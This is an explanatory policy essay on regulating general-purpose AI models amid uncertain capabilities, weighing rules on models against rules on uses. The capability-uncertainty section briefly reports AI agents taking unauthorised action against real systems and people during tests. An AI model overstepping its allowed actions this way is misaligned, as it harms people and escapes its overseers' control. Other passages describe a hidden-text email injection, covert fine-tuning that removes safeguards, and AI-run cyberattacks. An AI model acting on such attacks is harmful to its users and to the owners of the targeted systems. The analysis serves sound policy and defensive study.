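# Regulating general-purpose AI models when their capabilities are uncertain

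## What general-purpose AI models are and what is uncertain about them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks competently and that other companies can build into their own products. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The same model may draft contracts for a law firm, write software for a bank and help a teenager with homework. Product rules are usually based on what a product is for and what it can do. Developers of general-purpose models cannot fully know either in advance, which makes the models awkward to regulate.

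*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal category of general-purpose AI models to the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024.

### How developers make and release a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, divides the development of general-purpose AI models into stages. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data, then pre-train the model. The model is a network of simple processing units, and its "weights" are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. In a language model, the training software compares the model's guess at the next word in a text with the actual word, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this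 over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers do not program the resulting abilities by hand. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Developers then refine it in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer, which makes feedback much cheaper.

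A model's capabilities also depend on how much computation it uses to answer a question. Newer "reasoning" models produce a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer, and they solve harder problems when they take more steps. Until about 2024, most progress came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that gains have since come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

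Many leading developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that runs an online service can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the service off. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them, and people who download them can remove the safeguards more easily than users of an online service can.

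Developers can also limit access to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to eleven launch partners and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By October the company offered security professionals three tiers of access to its models' hacking abilities. Developers also use some models only internally.

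*Recital 97*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the AI Act, distinguishes a model from an "AI system", which needs further components such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. An AI agent is also a system. Its builders give a model tools, such as a browser and a memory, along with software called "scaffolding" that lets it plan and act over many steps. The European Commission notes that the Act does not define agents, but that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

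The supply chain runs from the developer, sometimes through a company that fine-tunes the model, to a company that builds a product, then to the business or public body that uses the product, and finally to the person dealing with that organization. For example, a clinic may use a booking assistant that runs on another company's model. The clinic knows its patients but almost nothing about the training data, and the developer, which does know the data, has never heard of the clinic. Schwab and colleagues add that every system inherits the capabilities of the model it is built on, though no single application displays all of them.

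### General-purpose, foundation, generative and frontier models

Four terms circulate for these models, and they overlap without being synonyms.

"General-purpose AI model" is the EU's legal term. Article 3(63) of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the developer places the model on the market, so it covers both downloadable weights and online services. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The definition depends heavily on the words "significant" and "competently", but the Article does not define either.

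"Foundation model", a term used in US law and in research, means nearly the same as "general-purpose AI model". It refers to a model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The term emphasizes what people build on top of the model.

A generative model produces text, images, sound or video. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission treats large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose models. But a program that only composes piano melodies is generative without being general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, even though it predicts the structures of biological molecules rather than producing text or media, because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks.

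A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. A model can drop out of this category without changing, as more capable models are released. Legislators who want a fixed threshold sometimes use the amount of computation in training instead. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

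### Four kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about general-purpose AI models includes several distinct gaps in knowledge. Developers cannot fully predict what a training run will produce. Once trained, a model may have abilities that nobody has tested. Other people can then change what it can do by adding tools or training it further. Even when an ability has been measured well, the measurement does not show how much harm will follow.

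**What a training run will produce.** Before a large run, developers can forecast one number rather well. This is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and e is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate the other constants from completed training runs. The loss falls smoothly as N and D increase.

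A model's useful abilities are much harder to predict than its loss. Some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones, so small trial runs do not reveal them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that if researchers hold the mix of training data fixed, models that reach the same loss have similar abilities, even when their designs differ. However, the relation between loss and a particular ability is not always predictable, and the ability does not always improve as loss falls. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy on tasks often follows a simple curve in controlled experiments but frequently does not in realistic conditions.

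Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a capability jump that was hard to predict. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, called exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The researchers write that they had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A company's account of its own product deserves some caution, but the UK government's AI Security Institute ran separate tests and also found an improvement over earlier models. Although Anthropic knew it was building a model that was better at programming, the earlier model's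 near-zero success rate gave little indication of how large the jump in exploit writing would be.

A finished model can have abilities that nobody has tested. On 19 July 2026, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Akhil Mathew were discussing the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939 about maps that move points in space according to polynomial formulas. The conjecture was that if such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must undo it. Mathew wondered whether a counterexample existed. Alpöge, who also works at Anthropic, passed the question to the company's Claude Fable model, which produced one in three dimensions, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026).

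A student can check the result by hand. The map sends three different points, among them (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the single point (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. *让张益唐苦熬7年的雅可比猜想，Fable 5竟一夜推翻证伪* (2026), from the technology outlet 新智元, reports that Aaron Lou of OpenAI then got essentially the same counterexample from an internal version of OpenAI's Codex, without web search. Lou had the advantage of knowing that a counterexample existed, but it still looks as though models at two companies were capable of finding it, and people learned this because someone happened to ask.

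Models can also behave in unwanted ways that nobody has tested for. Schwab and colleagues cite reports from July 2026 that AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The AI Security Institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

Post-training can substantially change a model's performance without changing the computation spent on pre-training, which is one reason models trained with similar amounts of computation differ so much. Downstream companies can do some post-training themselves, sometimes with unintended effects. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, as the maker of a companion app might. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice,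 yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

Developers can also train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, so abilities can spread beyond the company that first developed them.

Scaffolding changes what a model achieves without changing its weights. Carlini and colleagues used a fairly simple set-up to look for software flaws. The model ranked the files in a program by how likely they were to contain a flaw, separate copies worked through the files, and a final copy checked the reports. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found a flaw that had been there for 27 years. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that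 rules based only on the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

**How capability turns into harm.** A model that can find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. Carlini and colleagues, who have a stake in the answer, expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term. Much depends on factors outside the model, such as how fast volunteer maintainers can fix their code. When the researchers published, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

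In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to assess how far the need to obtain materials would still prevent novices from doing so.

Models that do well on tests can also have ordinary weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that had done well on standard tests still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Capability scores are a poor guide to the harm a model may cause, whether that harm comes from its weaknesses or its strengths.

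### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Models change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Lawmakers who act early may entrench useless or damaging rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The evidence is slow to arrive partly because research takes time and partly because developers keep private much of what they know about the data they used and what went wrong in their own tests, sometimes for legitimate commercial reasons.

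Evidence about what AI can do can become outdated within months, as happened with the report itself. It was published in February 2026 and drew on work published before December 2025. It listed solving mathematical problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, but the Jacobian counterexample followed in July.

The report makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma does not by itself favour early or late action. Xavier argues for acting on the best available evidence and revising the rules as more comes in. This does not settle how much evidence is enough to justify a costly duty.

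The disagreements are over three questions. Should the law regulate the model or only its uses? How much should it require of developers while the evidence is incomplete? And are there reliable tests and workable standards to make such requirements meaningful?

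## The case for rules on the model itself

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Over the next two years, campaigners and researchers argued for adding them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, made an early case in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Ten organisations, including the digital-rights groups Access Now and EDRi, followed with an open letter, *Call for better protections of people affected* (2022). These campaigners worried about biased and unreliable models, and about small European companies bearing the legal burden for faults introduced by large foreign developers.

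*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) focuses instead on models capable enough to endanger public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Its 24 authors include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper says that rules for particular sectors are valuable but would probably miss some of the gravest risks.

The two camps share several arguments, but those arguments do not all support the same duties.

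### Products inherit what training puts into a model

The central argument is that the law should start with the model because every product built on it inherits its capabilities. For example, Schwab and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that a model's ability to produce sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety training, yet people can generate the material wherever the model is available. Products also inherit the model's faults. The Future of Life Institute points to an anti-Muslim bias that researchers found in one language model. If uncorrected, the bias could appear in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and the companies behind those products would discover it only by experimenting.

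Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from work on training data. Only whoever controls the training run can remove harmful examples before training. Bengio and colleagues report that doing so can be ten times as effective as later defences at stopping people from fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes. The model may also lose some useful abilities as a result.

A model's capabilities can still improve after its original training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes improvements that don't come from a better base model. In one case, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model matched larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, by using more computation on each answer. One review of techniques applied after training found that most of them improved test scores by more than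 a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The weaker claim that the developer decides where everyone else starts still holds. Goemans and several co-authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how the law treats developers, but they do not propose removing model rules. They want additional rules for the systems that people build on models, for the companies that provide them and for cloud services. They also suggest that developers estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit.

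### What downstream companies can see and change

A company must understand a fault in a model and be able to alter the model to repair it. *Call for better protections of people affected* argues that downstream companies can usually do neither. They do not control the model or know the reasoning behind its design, and they could hardly process the training data even if they had it.

The evidence only partly supports this. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews technical experiments and figures from the platforms that distribute models. It covers anyone who modifies a model that someone else developed, which is a large group. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them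 apparently modified versions of others.

Companies that build on another developer's model know only part of how it was developed, and those that reach it through an API may be unable to fix a risk even after finding one. Yet they can change the model's behavior a great deal, sometimes by accident. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues describe, researchers used OpenAI's API to covertly fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened models' safety training, so a company could break a safeguard this way without noticing.

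How much a company can change a model depends on how the developer releases it. The table shows the range of release options, adapted from Bengio and colleagues.

| Access | What the downstream company can change | Who can repair the model |
|---|---|---|
| API | Instructions, tools and filters around the model | The developer, for all customers at once |
| API with fine-tuning | The model's behaviour too, through further training | The developer, but each company must recheck its own version |
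| Downloadable weights | The weights, including any safeguards trained into them | Each company, for its own copy |
| Weights, training data and code | The same, with the data open to inspection | Each company, with a better chance of finding the cause |

Developers also cannot predict every modification, and they rarely know much about medicine, banking or schools. The letter's signatories accept that whoever puts a model to a high-risk use is best placed to arrange human oversight and extra testing for that use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) makes the more general recommendation that a company should handle the risks that it has the information and ability to act on, or for which it is much better equipped than others in the supply chain. Under that rule, the developer will usually be responsible for faults that arise in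 training.

### One flaw, 1,000 companies

The Future of Life Institute also argues that assessing the model once would reduce the burden on the hundreds of companies that build on it.

Suppose 1,000 companies use a model with a security flaw. Hidden text in an email can trick the model into sending a user's private data to a stranger. The developer can fix the model for €800,000. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that a developer would spend roughly that much on extra testing, documentation and quality management for a fairly large model. Alternatively, each company can build its own defence for €20,000, a figure from the low end of a European Commission estimate for documenting one high-risk system. Suppose also that each company must spend €2,000 checking that its product still works after the developer changes the model. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face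 has warned that products tuned to one version of OpenAI's models could suddenly break when the company updates them.

If the companies act alone, they spend €20 million between them. If the developer repairs the model and the repair works for everyone, the total is €2.8 million.

Now let n be the number of companies, U the developer's cost, d each company's cost of building its own defence, a its cost of checking the update, and s the share of companies for which the developer's repair actually solves the problem. The remaining companies still have to build their own defence. Starting with the developer is cheaper when

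U + na + (1 − s)nd < nd, which means s > U/(nd) + a/d

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, so the developer's repair pays for itself if it works for more than 14% of the companies.

| Case | Developer repairs first | Companies act alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 companies, repair works for all | €2.8 million | €20 million |
| 1,000 companies, repair works for half | €12.8 million | €20 million |
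| 1,000 companies, repair works for one in ten | €20.8 million | €20 million |
| 30 companies, repair works for all | €0.86 million | €0.6 million |

The last row shows that central repair saves money only if the model has enough users, here at least 45. The third row shows a more serious problem, which is that some flaws are harmful only in certain settings. For example, a model might give adult drug doses unless someone states the patient's age. This does no harm in a quiz for pharmacy students, but in a children's clinic it could kill a patient. The developer does not know which product a request comes from. It could train the model never to give doses, but that would ruin the product for hospitals that use it properly. The clinic can easily fix the problem by making its software supply the child's age and weight.

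Anderljung and colleagues concede the general point that harm may "depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development", and opponents of model rules base their case on it. The example also assumes that all 1,000 companies would notice the flaw and be able to defend against it. In practice some would not, which is a reason for the developer to act first.

### Severe misuse does not need a regulated product

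Anderljung and colleagues argue against relying on sector rules alone, mainly because if a model has a dangerous ability that nobody predicted, the people who exploit it will often be criminals or hostile governments, which regulators cannot supervise as they would a bank. Rules for certifying medical devices, for example, do not cover a criminal who uses a general coding assistant to break into a hospital's computers. There has since been at least one clear case of such misuse. Goemans and colleagues note that in autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

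Criminals will not obey rules on models either. Such rules can help only by making developers find and restrict dangerous abilities before criminals can use them. That requires tests that detect those abilities and safeguards that withstand attacks, but Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Restrictions also hinder legitimate users, such as hospital security staff who want the same coding skills for defense.

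Williams and colleagues call verified examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they add that it is difficult to prove that a particular modification caused a particular harm. This argument for rules on the model itself also applies only to models that give an attacker substantial help, so it does not justify putting a small translation model through a weapons assessment.

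### Nobody can recall published weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied. According to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms. Once people have their own copies, the developer can only publish a repaired version and hope that they install it. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which deters casual users but not determined ones.

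Any useful check therefore has to come before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) proposed that developers first offer foundation models under controlled access and publish the weights only once a regulator is confident that the developer can manage the risks. The institute, an independent research body, opposed a general exemption for open-source models but would have let regulators exempt those built for public benefit.

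A release that cannot be undone may still add little risk if equally capable weights are already public. Researchers call this added risk the "marginal risk", and Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases can add up to a large one. Withholding weights also has drawbacks, because people use downloadable models to keep sensitive data on their own computers, to study how models fail and to serve languages that big developers neglect.

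Rules for the leading developers may also only delay the spread of an ability, not prevent it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software.

Theft of a model's weights would be just as irreversible, and the thief would ignore any licence. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The risk of theft is a strong argument for security duties, particularly as a developer might otherwise spend no more on protecting its weights than they are worth to it commercially.

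### Developers do not pay for all the harm

When someone uses a model to make fake sexual images of a real person, the victim suffers most of the harm. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an ordinary market failure, in which a company spends too little on preventing harm to other people. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one that does not.

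Contracts can shift responsibility further away from the developer. During the AI Act negotiations, EU governments proposed a clause that, as the Ada Lovelace Institute read it, would have let developers give up responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Responsibility would then have fallen on downstream companies that lacked the resources and access to deal with all the risks.

This argument is sound, but it does not by itself justify special rules on models, because courts could instead make developers pay compensation. Compensation works adequately when the harm is modest and the victim can show who caused it. With general-purpose models, the harm may be caused by the developer, the company that fine-tuned the model, the company that built the product or the user, and outsiders often lack the records to tell which. Compensation is also a weak deterrent when the damage would exceed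 everything the developer owns. The case for imposing duties before harm occurs is therefore strongest when the harm could be catastrophic. The same reasoning supports duties on downstream companies, since they can also harm other people.

### Which duties these arguments support

Inherited faults and missing information are problems with any model that other companies build on, even a weak one. These problems support requiring developers of all general-purpose models to provide documentation of what they tested, which faults they know about, what the model is unsuitable for and what changed in the latest version. A clinic using the model needs this information to guard against its weaknesses.

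Documentation is also cheap. The Future Society, a non-profit that favours strict rules, allowed €360,000 per model for documentation and quality management together, nearly all of it for the quality management system. It used Commission figures that put documentation alone at €20,000 to €30,000. The bigger difficulty is getting the information to the people who need it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes how safety information becomes separated from a model as others modify and redistribute it, and proposes machine-readable records that would accompany each new version.

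Severe misuse and irreversible release are concerns mainly for the most capable models. These concerns support heavier duties to assess dangerous abilities, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Some of these duties need to start before release, since a model can cause trouble while only its developer is using it, as happened during testing in 2026.

Some advocates wanted much stricter rules for every model. The *Call for better protections of people affected* would have applied the AI Act's full requirements for high-risk systems to all developers of general-purpose models. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted independent audits of all foundation models before release and compared the models to the riskiest class of medical device. The arguments above do not support such strict rules for every model. An outside audit of a modest model might find faults worth fixing, but the danger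 of a catastrophe cannot justify the audit if the model is incapable of causing one.

Compliance costs also favor putting the heaviest duties on the largest models. The Future Society estimated that complying with the strictest proposal then under negotiation would cost 0.07% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations, but 1.34% for one trained with 10^24. The estimates predate any technical standards, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern is more believable, because part of the cost is the same for every model and is therefore a larger share of the investment in a smaller one. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) therefore proposed three tiers. About ten developers of cutting-edge models would have had the full set of duties, about 14 developers of other general-purpose models a smaller set, and more than 400 providers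 of generative AI systems a smaller one still. The AI Act as adopted also separates basic duties for general-purpose models from heavier ones for models with systemic risk.

Incident reporting fits this division least well. A chatbot built on an unremarkable model can harm many people if millions use it, and the model's developer may be the only one able to see that the same problem is occurring in dozens of products. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested counting users as well as measuring capability, for example by adding duties once a service reaches 45 million people, about a tenth of the EU's population. At least for incident reporting, using both measures seems better than using capability alone.

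## The case for regulating uses instead of models

In November 2023, while EU negotiators were finalizing the AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules on foundation models. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they argued that the risks come from how people apply AI and not from the technology itself. Their position was partly industrial policy, meant to help European companies compete in the "global race of AI". Two of those companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had pressed for lighter rules.

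The three governments would still have required every developer of a foundation model to publish a model card covering the model's size, intended uses, known limits and results in tests for bias and security. A new AI body could have checked the cards, and companies could have reported developers that broke the code of conduct. Developers would have faced no penalties at first, but sanctions might have followed if they repeatedly left breaches uncorrected. The governments also opposed a separate, heavier tier of duties for some models.

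So even these opponents of regulating models accepted compulsory disclosure. The disagreement is about whether the law should require anything more of a developer before someone uses the model for a particular purpose.

### The same ability can help or harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the fullest version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects, but over decades, as people and institutions adapted. They think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency duties for developers.

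Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. The attacker might ask a model to summarise an employee's public profile and then to write that person a friendly email. A salesperson makes the same two requests. Only the attacker's own software connects the steps, and the model has no access to it. The developer therefore can't block the attacker's requests without also blocking the salesperson's. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

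Supporters of regulating uses also doubt that a developer can anticipate what will go wrong in each setting. Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying on the doctor's diagnosis. Epic made this mistake with a tool built for one purpose, and a general-purpose model has thousands, most of them unknown to its developer.

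This argument is convincing against making developers responsible for every harm, but less so against requiring them to test for a few abilities that would be dangerous in many settings. A developer can find out whether its model can write working exploits without foreseeing every use. The phishing example also favours the argument, because writing an email is far more ordinary than breaking into a network and copying its files, even though professional security testers do that too.

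### A hiring tool

Rules on use work well when an identifiable organisation makes decisions about people who can complain. Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose model to shortlist from 1,000 applicants, half of them women, and it picks 100 men and 60 women. A regulator doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model to ask the employer why it shortlisted 20% of the men and 12% of the women. The employer chose the criteria, holds the records and can stop using the model. Many countries banned discrimination in hiring long before language models existed, and those laws apply whether a model or a manager draws up the shortlist.

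Testing the model itself would reveal less, because the result depends on the job, the employer's instructions and who applied. An employer may use the same model only to schedule interviews. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even "hiring" is too broad for the law to label high-risk, since it includes both rejecting candidates and reading text from a scanned page.

Similar laws cover many other serious uses. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, whether or not they use AI. Regulators also introduced new limits on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

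Two problems remain even in the hiring case. The employer needs information from the developer about the model's known biases. And if thousands of employers use the same model, an applicant with an unusual career history could be rejected by all of them, though no employer has broken the law. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) discusses such correlated failures and suggests that open models could reduce them, because companies can customise them more easily.

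Existing law also covers less than this argument implies. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed a system's uses nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm. That delay is tolerable when an employer can reconsider an applicant or pay compensation, but it would not be for an attack that kills thousands of people.

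### Model size and small developers

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to selecting models by their cost and the amount of computation used to develop them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

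These objections imply that the bill was both too narrow and too broad. It covered too few models if small ones can be as dangerous as large ones, and too many uses if a large model is harmless when it answers questions about parcel deliveries. Regulating uses would deal with the second problem, but it would deal with the first only where a regulator can reach the person using the small model.

Opponents of model rules also worry about the burden on small developers. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, replied that the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million at cloud prices of the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz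 added in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) that the bill mostly required developers to publish and follow a safety policy.

Wiener's reply addresses cost well, but a higher threshold would worsen the other problem Newsom raised. It would spare more small developers the paperwork and also exempt more dangerous small models from the law, so no single threshold can solve both problems.

Requiring developers of open models to monitor use or recall copies would amount to banning them from publishing weights, because they can do neither after release. They can meet a requirement to test models before release and publish the results.

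Newsom did not argue for leaving models unregulated. He wrote in his veto message that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that developers must adopt safety protocols. The state has since passed a law on frontier models. The veto therefore supports the case against SB 1047's design much better than the case for regulating only uses.

### Risk beyond what existing tools allow

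Defenders of open models often ask for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing sources already pose. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads may add none if Wikipedia has the same explanation. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk and worked through two examples, summarised below as they stood in early 2024.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
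|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already did this |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms removing the images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Much easier for non-experts, with documented victims |
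| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since many image models run on a phone |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Models already released stay in circulation |

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) assessed open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models or existing technology. It judged this risk low for finding software flaws and considerable for creating non-consensual sexual images, so the method does not automatically favour open release. It also found six of seven earlier misuse studies incomplete as evidence of added risk. By January 2025 there was high-level consensus on judging openness by marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

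The method works poorly when risk builds up over many releases. Suppose each new model makes serious attacks 5% more likely. After n releases, the risk is 1.05^n times what it was at the start, so ten releases raise it by 63%. A reviewer who accepts a 5% increase and compares each model only with the one before would approve all ten. Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would show the total increase, but blocking only the tenth would prevent just the last 5% rise. Limiting the total requires a general rule that applies from the first release.

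*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. Until developers make such comparisons, neither side can say with much confidence whether a particular release has a high or low marginal risk. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

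### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For biological weapons, that includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines. For cyberattacks, it includes fixing software flaws quickly and keeping backups offline. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can get powerful models, because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that concentrating AI in a few companies would create single points of failure, as reliance on Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s, when computer worms spread through the many machines running it.

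Part of their objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to resolve the disagreement.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson challenged them on whether AI is normal. They replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By that measure, an emergency order forbidding a release needs far more justification than a disclosure law. They point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption, which it eventually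 abandoned. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy because organisations take time to change, but they accept that attackers do not have to wait for that. They write that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, because doing so requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies.

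That last admission is a serious problem for their position. A policy of resilience protects nobody until someone pays for it and carries it out. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks, and one of the funds they describe, from Microsoft and OpenAI, had just $2 million. A government can also pursue resilience and limit releases at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They estimate that restrictions can provide a few months at most, which helps only if defenders use that time.

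### An agent that attacks computer systems

In November 2026 Google's threat researchers described what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, which Russian-speaking hackers ran with an AI system named exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Rules for employers, hospitals or banks are little help here, because the hackers have no licence that a regulator could revoke. Criminal law applies, but the police must identify the attackers and reach them, possibly in a country that will not cooperate.

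This case still offers some support for resilience. The attack tools were fast but left plenty of traces. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one of them exploited flaws for which patches already existed, so victims who had installed the updates would have been safe from those exploits. A law requiring operators of important systems to install updates promptly would be a rule on use, and probably a good one, though it would not help against flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

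A rule on the model could achieve more against attackers who use an online service, where the developer can close their account, than against those who download the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines duties that would apply while a model is running, including duties on the cloud companies that run it. It covers twenty ways to monitor, verify or control such use, fifteen of which already have a technical basis in commercial products. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and many lose their effectiveness when people run models on their own machines. Model rules therefore offer partial protection against this kind of attack, while rules on regulated users offer almost none.

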